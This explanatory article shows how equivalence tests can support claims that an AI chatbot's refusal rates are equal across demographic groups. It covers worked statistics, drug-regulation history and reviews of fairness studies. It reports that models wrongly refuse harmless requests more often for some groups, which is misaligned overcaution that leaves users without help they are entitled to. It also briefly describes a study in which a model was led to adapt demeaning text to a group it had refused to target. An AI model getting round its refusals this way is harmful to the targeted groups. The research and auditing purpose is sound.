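# Equivalence tests for showing that an AI system's safety performance is the same across demographic groups

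## Why finding no significant difference does not show that groups are treated the same

An equivalence test is a statistical procedure for showing that two quantities differ by no more than a tolerance, called the margin, chosen before the data are seen. Clinical researchers use it to show that two treatments have the same effect, and ecologists, chemists and psychologists have since adopted it. In AI safety, it can test the claim that a system is about as safe for one demographic group as for another. People often support that claim with the more familiar significance test, which starts by assuming no difference between the groups and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. A nonsignificant result does not show that the system treats the groups alike, though readers tend to conclude that it does.

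The typical system here is a chatbot built on a large language model. Its developer trains it to decline harmful requests, and it then declines some harmless ones too. How often it does so can depend on who seems to be asking. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models routine text-classification tasks and told them to answer as a member of a stated group. Averaged across models and tasks, the models wrongly refused 14.67% of the time when answering as a Black person and 4.32% when answering as a man, though several of the newer models hardly refused at all. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma-3 gave evasive non-answers to 28.6% of prompts from users whose stated profile was Black and 20.0% from those whose stated profile was White. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that merely naming an identity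 group in a harmless prompt can also trigger a refusal.

Developers also run their own comparisons. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* covers two genders, four races and ethnicities, and 66 tasks, mostly in English. Because gaps vary so much between models, a claim that a system has none needs evidence about that system.

### A gap of four points

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot harmless requests from two groups. The chatbot refuses 10 of 100 requests (10%) from the smaller group and 60 of 1,000 (6%) from the larger one. The four-point difference might be due to chance in which requests were chosen.

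A significance test starts by assuming a null hypothesis, here that the two true refusal rates, the ones the chatbot would show over an endless supply of such requests, are equal. The best guess at that shared rate is 70 in 1,100, or 6.4%. If that guess is right, the gap between a sample of 100 and a sample of 1,000 will typically differ from zero by about 2.6 percentage points (the standard error), so the observed gap is about 1.6 standard errors from zero. Gaps at least that large, in either direction, would occur in about 12% of repeated audits. This 12% is the p-value, the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. By convention, a result is significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Because the p-value here is 0.12, the auditors will report "no significant difference in refusal rates".

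The calculation behind the p-value of 0.12 assumes that the groups are equal, so the result does not mean there is a 12% chance that they are.

A confidence interval gives a better idea of what the auditor has learned. It is the range of true differences that the data do not rule out at a stated confidence level. For two rates and reasonably large samples, the 90% interval is the observed gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, this time without assuming that the rates are equal:

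$$0.04 \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100} + \frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{1000}}$$

The 90% confidence interval runs from roughly −1 to +9 percentage points. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 90% of intervals built this way would contain the true value, as Krishnamachari (2026) explains for 95% intervals in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*. Zero and eight are both inside the interval and equally far from the observed difference of four. The data therefore support the claim that the chatbot treats the groups alike about as well as they support the claim that it wrongly refuses the small group eight points more often, and they are too weak to establish either.

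A significance test can raise a false alarm, declaring a difference where none exists, or it can miss a real difference. The 0.05 threshold holds false alarms to about one in twenty, but it does not limit misses, which depend on the size of the true gap and the amount of data. A test's power is its chance of reaching the conclusion it is designed to establish when that conclusion is true. If the true rates are 10% and 6%, a significance test on 100 and 1,000 requests respectively has a power of only a little over a third, so the auditor would miss the gap nearly two times in three.

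A standard significance test limits false alarms, which is the wrong error to guard against when making a safety claim. A false alarm leads the developer to investigate a difference that does not exist, but a missed difference leaves one group with a worse system that is documented as performing equally well for everyone.

### The same rates with more data, or less

If the auditor collected ten times as many requests and found exactly the same rates, the p-value would drop below one in a million, even though the chatbot had not changed. The table also includes a half-sized audit and a very large one with a much smaller gap.

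| Requests (small group, large group) | Wrongly refused | Gap in points | p-value | 90% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 500 | 5 and 30 | 4.0 | 0.27 | −3.2 to 11.2 |
| 100 and 1,000 | 10 and 60 | 4.0 | 0.12 | −1.1 to 9.1 |
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 100 and 600 | 4.0 | under 0.000001 | 2.4 to 5.6 |
| 10,000 and 100,000 | 660 and 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.016 | 0.2 to 1.0 |

The significance test passes a system whose gap might be nine points, yet in the last row it flags one whose gap is much smaller. With 10,000 and 100,000 requests, the difference between 6.6% and 6.0% is significant, and a headline could truthfully say that the chatbot discriminates. But the interval limits the gap to about one percentage point. Whether a gap that size matters is a judgment about the people and the requests involved, and many reasonable people would accept it.

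Two results with nearly the same p-value can also carry very different amounts of information. In a second comparison in *Dialect vs Demographics*, the prompts hint at race through dialect and the user states no profile. Gemma-3 gave evasive answers to 116 prompts in African American Vernacular English and to 95 in the control condition, out of about 2,200 each. Treating the prompts as independent, the p-value is about 0.14, close to the 0.12 of the worked example, but the 90% interval for the difference in rates runs only from about −0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. That interval is reassuring to someone who considers a two-point difference tolerable, which the p-value alone would not be.

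A defender of the significance test could fairly reply that the auditor should have planned a big enough sample. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) supplies formulas for this and describes the statistical side of fairness audits as largely overlooked. Planning does help. With 1,000 and 10,000 requests, a nonsignificant result would have meant an interval reaching no higher than about three points, so "no significant difference" would have been some evidence of similar treatment. But that evidence comes from the narrow interval, which the auditor could compare directly with a margin. Planning a big enough sample also doesn't help the system in the last row, which fails because its sample was so large.

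### Who gains from a small sample

The organisation that wants a favourable result often also decides how much data to collect. If the true rates are again 10% and 6%, a significance test misses the gap less than one time in a hundred with 1,000 requests from the first group and 10,000 from the second. It misses the gap nearly two times in three with 100 and 1,000 requests, and about three times in four with 50 and 500. Collecting less data therefore saves the organisation money and makes it more likely that the test will find no significant difference.

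Treating a nonsignificant difference as proof of equal treatment rewards small audits, even when nobody intends to mislead. A team on a tight budget runs a small audit, finds no significant difference and publishes, while a more careful team with an identical system runs a large audit, finds the gap and has to explain it. An equivalence test reverses this incentive. The starting assumption is that the gap is too large, and the data must rule that out, so a small sample makes the test harder to pass.

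Treating a non-significant difference as proof of equal treatment is riskiest for small groups, because auditors have the least data on them. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, give the example of AI models that detect mutations of the gene *EGFR* in lung cancer from pathology slides. Patients of Asian ancestry made up 6.1% of a cohort of 1,465, or about 89 people. If a quarter of them carry the mutation, as in the cohort overall, the rate of missed mutations in that group is based on about 22 patients, and a single patient changes it by more than four percentage points. With so few patients, a significance test will miss all but the largest differences between groups.

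Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, directly tested how significance depends on sample size, using synthetic patients so that they knew the true disparities. Their audit covered 16 disease-prediction tasks and 15 attributes such as race, income and insurance. The number of times an attribute produced a significant gap correlated only moderately with the raw size of the gap (a rank correlation of 0.56). When they divided each gap by the smallest gap that the data could reliably detect, the correlation rose to 0.78. Whether an attribute's gap was significant therefore depended largely on whether the sample was big enough to detect it. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit that finds no significant gap has at least three possible explanations, which its output cannot distinguish: the disparity is absent, the diagnostic examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for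 a disparity to be detected. Their synthetic data establish nothing about real patients, but knowing the true disparities is an advantage when testing the audit procedure.

### How often people make the mistake

Watson and colleagues write that fairness assessments often conclude a model is fair because a difference was not statistically significant. They give no count, and no published survey of fairness studies seems to provide one.

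Researchers in other fields have measured how often articles treat a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. For *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten psychology journals, all of which mentioned a nonsignificant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the result as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility of an effect the study had failed to find. They coded strictly, counting it as an error to call two groups "similar" and picking the most revealing statement where an article contained several. Under a narrower definition, which covers only articles that explicitly claimed no effect in the wider population, the estimate is 54% to 62%. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition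 research* found that 37 of the 44 article titles based on a nonsignificant result stated that there was no effect. Fairness research probably has the same problem, though that is an inference from neighbouring fields.

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested three language models on harmful requests, where refusing is the right response and a low refusal rate leaves a group less protected. They filled 800 templates asking for demeaning content with the names of 41 groups. Refusal patterns differed significantly for every pairing of model and attribute except OpenAI's GPT-4o across five gender groups, where the p-value was 0.087. Khorramrouz and Levy call this the only combination that "does not show any refusal bias" and discuss it as a challenge to earlier findings of gender bias. But with 800 prompts per group and refusal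 rates near one half, where estimates are least precise, a 90% interval for the gap between two genders would extend about four percentage points either way. Because every group received the same templates, comparing responses template by template could give a more precise estimate. The reported result is consistent with equal treatment, but also with a gap of a few points.

More often, readers have no subgroup result to misread. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Of these studies, 392 reported how many patients belonged to each sex, age or racial group, but only 77 (14% of the 545) also reported how well the product performed for those groups. An overall figure can hide a large difference between groups. A product that catches 84% of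 cases overall could be catching as few as 66% of those in women, if women make up 47% of the patients and the product misses nothing in men. Even when the group sizes are known, the groups are often too small to compare reliably. Walston and colleagues judged 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets probably inadequate for comparing the sexes.

The gaps in reporting extend beyond radiology. Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, scored 87 publications on ten items readers need to interpret a fairness result, and the average was 4.6. In language testing, *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment* found nine studies that compared subgroups of learners. Their samples were generally small, and the review rightly treats the findings as limited evidence.

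The radiology review also shows that even researchers writing about underpowered data can easily make this error. Walston and colleagues state that subgroup performance reporting "has not become more common in recent years". They estimate that the odds of a study including it rose by 3.9% with each publication year (p = 0.347, 95% interval from a 4.1% fall to a 12.7% rise). At the top of that range, the odds would more than triple in a decade.

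## How two one-sided tests reverse the burden of proof

Suppose the auditor of the chatbot that refused 10% of one group's harmless requests and 6% of another's had decided beforehand to tolerate a gap of up to two percentage points. (Two points is an arbitrary figure that keeps the arithmetic simple. A real margin needs an argument about harm.) Write Δ for the true gap, meaning the smaller group's refusal rate minus the larger group's, and δ for the margin. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the gap is at least as large as the margin, in either direction, and the alternative is that it is smaller:

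$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge \delta \qquad\qquad H_1: |\Delta| < \delta$$

### The two tests

A chatbot can breach the margin by refusing the smaller group at least two points more often than the larger one, or at least two points less often. The standard equivalence test, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks these possibilities separately. If *d* is the observed gap and *s* its standard error, the auditor calculates

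$$T_{\text{upper}} = \frac{\delta - d}{s} \qquad\qquad T_{\text{lower}} = \frac{d + \delta}{s}$$

The upper statistic is the distance from the observed gap up to +2 points, in standard errors, and the lower statistic is the distance down to −2 points. With reasonably large samples, an estimate falls more than 1.645 standard errors below the true value only 5% of the time, and that far above it equally often. So if the upper statistic exceeds 1.645, the auditor can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the true gap is +2 points or more. If the lower statistic exceeds 1.645, the auditor can reject the hypothesis that the gap is −2 points or lower. The chatbot passes only if both statistics exceed 1.645.

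With 100 requests from one group and 1,000 from the other, the observed gap is 4 points and the standard error is 3.1 points. The lower statistic is (4 + 2)/3.1, or 1.94 (p = 0.026), so the auditor can rule out that the chatbot favours the smaller group by two points or more. But the upper statistic is (2 − 4)/3.1, or −0.65 (p = 0.74), far below the critical value of 1.645, so the chatbot does not pass. The p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two, 0.74, because showing that the gap lies between two limits requires sufficient evidence for both.

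The two one-sided tests procedure uses the larger of the two p-values, whereas Hauck and Anderson proposed a more lenient rule that uses the difference between them. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, gave the example of p-values of 0.44 and 0.40. A study with these values is far from ruling out a large gap in either direction, but the difference is 0.04, so it would show equivalence under the lenient rule. Schuirmann granted that the rule has advantages when data are moderately imprecise, but objected that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study", and that such a study should have no chance of showing equivalence.

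### Why the pair needs no correction

TOST consists of two tests, each at the full 5% level, and needs no correction for multiple testing. Researchers who run many tests usually do have to make each one stricter, because every extra test is another chance of a false positive.

Suppose the true gap is +3 points, so the chatbot should not pass. It can pass only if the upper test wrongly concludes that the gap is below +2, which happens at most 5% of the time. The lower test must also reject, which can only make a wrongful pass rarer. If the true gap is −3 points, the same reasoning applies with the tests swapped. Since the gap cannot be both above +2 and below −2, at most one test can wrongly reject, and the overall risk of a wrongful pass stays at or below 5%.

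Berger and Hsu set out this argument for drug trials in 1996 under the name "intersection-union test". The null hypothesis is the union of two unacceptable ranges, and the system passes only in the intersection, where both are rejected. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, point out that the guarantee requires each one-sided test to keep its error rate to 5%. The usual formulas do this only approximately when the two groups vary by different amounts, so Knopov and Shvai checked the error rate by simulation. The argument also covers only a single comparison, so it doesn't solve the separate problem an auditor faces when comparing ten groups with a reference group.

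### Reading the result off a 90% interval

In practice nobody needs to calculate the two statistics, because a 90% confidence interval contains the same information. The upper test rejects when

$$\frac{\delta - d}{s} > 1.645$$

Multiplying both sides by *s* and rearranging gives

$$d + 1.645\,s < \delta$$

The upper test rejects when *d* + 1.645*s*, the top of the 90% interval, is below δ. The lower test rejects when *d* − 1.645*s*, the bottom of the interval, is above −δ. Both tests therefore reject exactly when both ends of the interval lie inside the margin. The tests and the interval agree perfectly only if the auditor uses the same standard error for both. With small samples, a somewhat larger number replaces 1.645 in both.

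The test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval, rather than the 95% interval many readers expect, because a 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end and each one-sided test concerns only one end. An auditor who requires a 95% interval to fit inside the margin is running each test at 2.5%, and one who requires a 99% interval is running each at 0.5%. Both are legitimate choices for a high-stakes system, but to get an interval as narrow as the 90% one, the auditor needs about 42% more requests at 95% and nearly two and a half times as many at 99%.

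A wider interval also makes it harder to show that a system is unacceptable. Suppose the system refuses 10% of 1,000 requests from one group and 6% of 10,000 requests from another. The 90% interval for the gap runs from 2.4 to 5.6 points and the 95% interval from 2.1 to 5.9, both entirely above the two-point margin. The 99% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5, so at that level the auditor can no longer conclude that the gap exceeds two points.

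Software makes it easy to mix up the levels. An example in marginaleffects' *Equivalence Tests*, a tutorial for a statistics package, compares pigs fed soy with pigs fed skim milk, using a margin of ±0.223 on a logarithmic scale. The output shows a 95% interval from −0.233 to −0.0255, which crosses the margin, and an equivalence p-value of 0.039, which passes. Both results are correct. The output omits the 90% interval, which runs from about −0.217 to −0.043 and lies within the margin. The tutorial also includes output from another package that labels the 90% interval a "95 percent two one-sided confidence interval". An audit report should therefore state the level of the interval and the level of each test.

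### What drug regulators did before

TOST comes from the regulation of generic drugs. To sell a copy of an existing drug, a company has to show that the body absorbs the copy about as well as the original, usually by giving both to a small number of volunteers. In the 1980s many companies analysed these studies with what Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), called the power approach. They ran a significance test, and if the difference was not significant at the 5% level, they estimated the test's power to detect a difference as large as the margin. If that estimate was at least 80%, they declared the products equivalent.

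The power approach resembles the argument that significance tests are acceptable if the planned sample is big enough. Schuirmann found two serious faults in the power approach.

When products pass because their difference is not significant and the estimated power is high enough, better data can turn a pass into a failure. In Schuirmann's example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. With a standard error of 6 units, the difference is not significant, the estimated power is high enough, and the products pass. With a standard error of 2 units, the same difference is significant and the products fail, although the more precise study gives much better evidence that the difference is below 20. TOST reverses both verdicts, because the 90% interval from the less precise study extends just past 20 units, while the interval from the more precise study ends below 14.

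The power approach also does not control the risk of passing products that differ too much. Some of its users believed this risk was 5%, the level of the significance test, and others believed it was 20%, because they required 80% power. In Schuirmann's calculations, the worst-case risk was about 6% for a study with 12 volunteers, nearly 10% with 42 and about 12% with 102, and it approaches 20% as studies grow. The actual risk in any one study also depends on how variable the measurements are, which nobody knows exactly. When a study is very precise, the risk drops to almost nothing, but so does the chance of passing products that should pass. In one such case, products whose true difference was about 60% of the margin almost never passed.

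With TOST, the risk of passing products that are not equivalent never exceeds the chosen level. Schuirmann found a range of true differences where the power approach was more likely to pass equivalent products, but its false-pass risk was nearly 10%. When Schuirmann allowed TOST the same risk, it did as well or better everywhere. TOST's weakness is that it can fail equivalent products when the data are imprecise. In one of the less precise designs, two identical products had slightly less than a 25% chance of passing, though they had practically none under the power approach.

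The FDA now accepts two products as bioequivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their average absorption lies between 80% and 125%. Researchers have only recently begun to apply equivalence tests to fairness. Watson and colleagues use them for cancer models, and *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) applies them to car-insurance prices.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

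Huang and Hooker sort audit results into three verdicts. A system passes if the interval lies entirely inside the margin and fails if it lies entirely outside. If the interval crosses an edge of the margin, the verdict is "insufficient information." They say this does not count as a pass and that the auditor should collect more data or follow an escalation procedure agreed in advance.

The table applies these verdicts to the earlier chatbot results and two new ones, with a margin of two points either way.

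| Requests (small group, large group) | Refusal rates | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1,000 | 10% and 6% | −1.1 to 9.1 | not significant (p = 0.12) | inconclusive (p = 0.74) |
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 10% and 6% | 2.4 to 5.6 | significant (p < 0.000001) | fail (p = 0.98) |
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 8% and 6% | 0.5 to 3.5 | significant (p = 0.012) | inconclusive (p = 0.50) |
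| 10,000 and 100,000 | 6.6% and 6.0% | 0.2 to 1.0 | significant (p = 0.016) | pass (p < 0.000001) |
| 10,000 and 100,000 | 6.2% and 6.0% | −0.2 to 0.6 | not significant (p = 0.42) | pass (p < 0.000001) |

A significant difference can occur with any of the three verdicts. A nonsignificant difference can occur with a pass or an inconclusive result, but hardly ever with a fail, because an interval that lies entirely beyond two points also excludes zero. In the row with 6.6% and 6.0%, both tests are right, because the gap is almost certainly real and almost certainly below two points.

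A high equivalence p-value means only that the system has not passed; the result could be a fail or inconclusive. To declare a fail, the auditor needs positive evidence that the gap exceeds the margin, which the interval rule provides. Under this rule, a system whose gap is within the margin will fail at most 5% of the time, the same limit that applies to wrongly passing a system.

More data usually resolves an inconclusive result, but not if the system's true gap is exactly at the two-point margin. Such a system will pass about 5% of the time, fail about 5% of the time and be inconclusive the other 90%, no matter how many requests the auditor sends. A system whose gap is close to the margin needs a very large sample, and at some point fixing the system makes more sense than collecting more data.

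### When only one direction matters

TOST is a pair of non-inferiority tests, one in each direction. The null hypothesis of a single non-inferiority test is that one named group fares worse than another by at least the margin. To test only non-inferiority for wrongful refusals, the auditor would run just the upper test, and the chatbot would pass if the upper end of the 90% interval was below two points, regardless of the lower end. This also takes less data than TOST because the chatbot can fail in only one direction.

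Suppose the chatbot refuses 2% of 1,000 harmless requests from the smaller group and 6% of 10,000 from the larger one. The 90% interval for the gap runs from −4.8 to −3.2 percentage points. The chatbot easily passes the non-inferiority test but fails the equivalence test. The non-inferiority test is the right one if the developer claims only that the smaller group is no worse off. A claim that the chatbot treats the groups alike would be false, because it refuses harmless requests from the larger group more often.

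A non-inferiority test fits best when only one direction of error is harmful and there is a particular group to protect. For harmless requests, the harm is too many refusals. For requests to write demeaning content about a group, as in Khorramrouz and Levy's study of selective refusal, the harm is too few, so the auditor would run the lower test instead. For some requests, such as questions about medicine doses, both directions are harmful. A chatbot that often declines them withholds useful information, and one that rarely declines them will sometimes give dangerous answers. If it declined one group's questions four points less often, it would pass a non-inferiority test for excess refusals, but a two-sided test would catch the difference. The two-sided test doesn't show which refusals were justified, though, so if the auditor can separate the harmless questions from the harmful ones, two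 one-directional tests, one for each kind, are more informative.

Whichever test the auditor uses, they have to fix its direction before the data come in, because someone who chooses it afterwards can always choose the direction that gives the more favorable result.

### Who should have to prove what

There is a moral argument for reversing the null hypothesis, which environmental lawyers debated long before anyone audited AI systems. *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* (Adelman, 2004) traces the argument to Talbot Page, an environmental economist who wrote in 1978 that wrongly clearing a dangerous chemical does far more harm than wrongly restricting a harmless one. Significance tests limit the less harmful mistake, wrongly restricting a harmless chemical. Supporters of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act on a serious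 threat before the science is certain, concluded that the industry should bear the uncertainty instead of its potential victims.

Many of them wanted to reverse the burden of proof by relaxing the significance level, so that weaker evidence of harm would be enough. Adelman considers this confused, because changing the level has no simple relation to the number of real harms a test misses. If the chatbot's auditor relaxed the level from 5% to 20%, a test on 100 requests from one group and 1,000 from the other would still miss a true gap between 10% and 6% about two times in five. Adelman proposes changing the hypothesis instead, using an equivalence test that drops the presumption of "benign until proven guilty".

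The case for putting the burden on the developer of an AI system is similar, and in some respects stronger. The developer has the usage logs, can easily generate test requests, decides when to release the system and earns money from it. People whose requests the system wrongly refuses usually see only their own conversations, so they cannot measure a gap between groups. Huang and Hooker assert without argument that the burden belongs with the firm in a regulatory audit, but these differences in access are a good reason to agree with them.

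If the test is run at the 5% level, a system with an unacceptable gap would pass no more than 5% of the time. This error rate is not a standard of proof, so the legal analogy stops here. A pass does not make it 95% certain that the gap is within the margin, because how certain anyone should be also depends on what they had reason to believe before the audit. Adelman cites a US appeals court that made a similar mistake, taking a 95% confidence level to mean that a scientific fact is at least 95% certain.

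The most serious objection is that fair systems will not pass if there is too little data. Suppose a chatbot refused exactly 6% of requests from each of two groups, with 100 requests from one group and 1,000 from the other. The 90% interval for the difference in refusal rates would extend about 4.1 points either way, so the chatbot could not pass at a margin of two points. Real studies can also have too little data. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two methods for training a model, which had not passed an equivalence test with two training runs per method. They estimate that the comparison had only about a 3% chance of passing, and that it would have needed about 12 runs per method for an 80% chance even if the methods were identical. Watson and colleagues studied a model that predicts the return of colorectal cancer, tested on 1,981 non-White and 2,249 White patients. Using a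 margin of 0.80 to 1.25 for the ratio between the groups, they found the data had essentially no power to show equal rates of missed recurrences.

This can harm the people the test is meant to protect. If a regulator keeps a useful medical model off the market because it has too little data on a small group, that group loses the benefit along with everyone else. Adelman acknowledges that overregulation sometimes does more harm than underregulation, and Huang and Hooker cite research on the risk that firms expecting parity requirements will invest less in accuracy. The argument from control is also weaker when test data are hard to collect. A chatbot developer can write another thousand test requests in an afternoon, but nobody can quickly find another thousand lung-cancer patients of Asian ancestry.

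Statistically, a fair system with too little data does not fail, because its result is inconclusive. Schuirmann likewise noted that a drug study that does not establish equivalence has not shown a difference either, and that a later study of the same products might establish equivalence. The burden of proof is therefore less lopsided than "guilty until proven innocent" suggests, since a developer who says the gap is acceptable and a critic who says it is not both have to prove their claims.

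But the reply helps a developer only if an inconclusive result has different consequences from a fail. If a regulator bars every system that has not passed, both results keep the system out of use. If it allows every system that has not failed, developers again have a reason to run small audits, because they can avoid failing by collecting little data. A workable rule would have to fall between these two. For example, the regulator could allow the system for a limited period while the developer gathers a stated amount of further data, and forbid the developer to advertise equal treatment in the meantime. This rule cannot be derived from a statistical test, and whoever sets the margin should set the consequences of an inconclusive result at the same time.

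*Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials* (Lindley, 1998) argues that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision and not purely a matter of inference, so the analysis should include the losses that follow from each mistake. Lindley analyzed a simple trial this way and got results that differed seriously from those of the usual tests. For a chatbot, someone would have to assign one loss to an undetected gap and another to withholding a fair system. This has the advantage of making explicit a judgment that is hidden in the choice of a 5% level. But it also gives the developer and the regulator two more numbers to dispute, which is probably one reason a fixed margin and a fixed error rate are easier to enforce.

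One could also publish the interval and leave out the verdict. Watson and colleagues want fairness assessments to emphasize the estimate and its interval over the yes-or-no conclusion, though they keep the conclusion. If the interval for a ratio runs from 0.98 to 1.04, they say, the report should give that range as well as saying that the model passed with margins of 0.80 and 1.25. Knopov and Shvai recommend printing the interval beside the margin, so that readers can see the direction of any remaining difference and how much the verdict depends on the margin. If the interval is 0.2 to 1.0 points, for example, a reader who thinks a two-point margin is far too generous can check that the chatbot would also have passed with a margin of 1.1.

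That argument strongly supports always reporting the interval, but it gives less reason to drop the verdict, at least when somebody has to decide whether to release or buy a system. If nobody has declared a margin beforehand, the person deciding will choose one after seeing the interval. A developer whose interval ends at 3.4 points could then set the margin at 3.5 and call the difference negligible.

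## Choosing which rate to compare and how groups are defined

A developer can also get a system to pass by choosing the groups or the rate after seeing the data. The claim "The chatbot treats Black and White users alike" could be about who is asking, whom the request is about, or which language or dialect the request is written in. The same model can pass under one of these definitions and fail under another.

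The counts in *Dialect vs Demographics* show how much the answers can differ. The study asked Google's Gemma-3 to complete 2,201 sentence openings from Wikipedia on politics, religion, race and gender. In some runs the user stated a race or nationality, and in others the instruction was written in a dialect. The table applies the two-point margin to the study's counts, treating the prompts as independent.

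| Comparison | Refusal rates | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| User says "Black" or "White" | 28.9% and 20.7% | 6.1 to 10.4 | fail |
| User says "Singaporean" or "White" | 18.8% and 20.7% | −3.8 to 0.1 | inconclusive |
| African American Vernacular English or standard American English | 5.4% and 4.5% | −0.2 to 1.9 | pass |
| Singaporean English or standard American English | 0.8% and 4.5% | −4.5 to −2.9 | fail |

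A developer could truthfully cite the third row as evidence that Gemma-3 treats Black and White users alike, and a critic could truthfully cite the first row as evidence that it does not.

The result also depends on what counts as a refusal. Nearly all of these refusals were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. If only outright refusals count, Gemma-3 refused the user who said "Black" 7 times and the user who said "White" 15 times. The interval for the gap then runs from −0.7 points to just below zero, so the comparison that failed badly now passes. The study counts evasions because the user doesn't get the sentence they asked for. That seems right, but an auditor has to decide whether to count them before collecting data.

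### Matched prompts and real traffic

An auditor can write matched prompts, which differ only in the group they name or suggest, or compare refusal rates in real traffic.

Matched prompts come from an older method for detecting discrimination by people. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with pairs of fictitious résumés, identical except for the name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The chapter argues that such experiments test "blindness", meaning whether the decision maker uses the attribute itself. Because the paired résumés also matched on characteristics correlated with race, such as neighbourhood, the experiment probably understated how much irrelevant characteristics affect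 callbacks.

The same limit applies to a chatbot that passes on matched prompts. Passing shows that adding "I'm Black" to an otherwise identical prompt changes the refusal rate by less than the margin. The chatbot may still refuse Black and White users at different rates, because real users also differ in what they ask and how they phrase it.

A comparison of real traffic includes all of those differences, so a pass would support a claim about the people who used the system in that period. But the auditor would learn little about why the rates were similar. A chatbot that ignored identity would still refuse one group more often if that group asked more questions about medicine doses. A chatbot could also treat a group worse and still pass if that group asked easier questions. Chat logs seldom record race, so the auditor would usually have to guess it, which adds errors.

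An auditor who uses matched prompts still has to decide what to hold constant. In another experiment the chapter describes, Ayres and Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain for cars at about 150 dealerships. They dressed the testers alike and gave them a script, but did not standardize their accents. The chapter defends this choice, arguing that accent is part of how people understand race. It also describes letting Black and White testers bargain however they naturally would, and considers neither approach better. An auditor faces the same choice with dialect. The auditor should hold dialect constant when testing whether a stated identity triggers refusals, but let it vary when supporting a claim about Black users in general, ideally with prompts that real speakers wrote. *Dialect vs Demographics* used one invented instruction per dialect and left the rest of the prompt in standard English,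 so its pass supports a much narrower claim than one about speakers of African American Vernacular English in general.

### Who is asking

Most studies of how a model's responses vary with who is asking use stated personas, because they are easy to create and the auditor knows each persona's group for certain. For example, *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) put questions from national election surveys to ten models, combining each question with 2,700 invented user biographies that varied in political ideology, race, gender, age and education.

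On the first attempt, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 25.5% of questions from conservative users, 16.2% from liberal users and 11.9% from users described as neutral. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B declined 43% of questions from Indigenous users and 25% from mixed-race users, and it refused White users less often than almost any other group. Meta's later Llama 4 Scout refused White users most often, at 11.9%. An equivalence result for one version of a model therefore may not hold for the next.

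The results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna come closest to showing that refusal rates are the same across groups. It declined only 2.4% of questions overall, and no attribute produced a spread of more than five percentage points. However, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used five points as a threshold for reporting a spread and did not declare it as an equivalence margin. They also give no intervals for the refusal rates. A gap of just under five points would be about twice the model's overall refusal rate.

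It is also unclear whether a refusal is an error here. A developer might not want its chatbot to give opinions on abortion, a topic on which Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 72% of the questions. Declining more often for conservatives is still unequal treatment, but an auditor who wants to measure wrongful refusals needs questions that the chatbot clearly should answer.

### Whom the request is about

When a user asks for something demeaning about a group, the people at risk are usually not in the conversation. Khorramrouz and Levy tested such requests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

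Among religions, all three models refused most often when the target was Jewish or Muslim and least often when the target was Taoist. Mexicans were among the three most protected nationalities in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least protected. Gemini and Llama protected transgender men and women more than men and women in general, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders.

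Khorramrouz and Levy's analysis could not support a claim that the groups are treated the same, because they declared no margin and calculated no interval for the gap between any two groups. They ran one test per attribute to check whether all its groups have the same mix of responses. Their significant results are good evidence that the groups are not treated identically, but an auditor who tolerates a gap of five points could not tell from the tests which pairs of groups exceed it. The design is still well suited to an equivalence test, since every group gets the same 800 requests.

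A model that passed such a test would have shown only that it refuses direct requests about each group roughly equally often. Khorramrouz and Levy tested indirect requests by taking demeaning text that Llama had agreed to write about one group and asking it to adapt the text to a group it had previously refused to demean. Human annotators judged about 90% of a sample of 500 attempts successful. Equal refusal of direct requests would still leave every group exposed, about equally, to users who know this trick.

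With image models, the picture can determine the group. *VISTA* (2026) reports that Qwen2-VL refused to describe Asian people in 50.8% of cases and Black people in 35.4%. Four of the six models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, and the largest gap between groups in any of them was one point. A model that almost never refuses will easily pass a test with a two-point margin, because its refusal rates have little room to differ. That result may not hold on more sensitive prompts.

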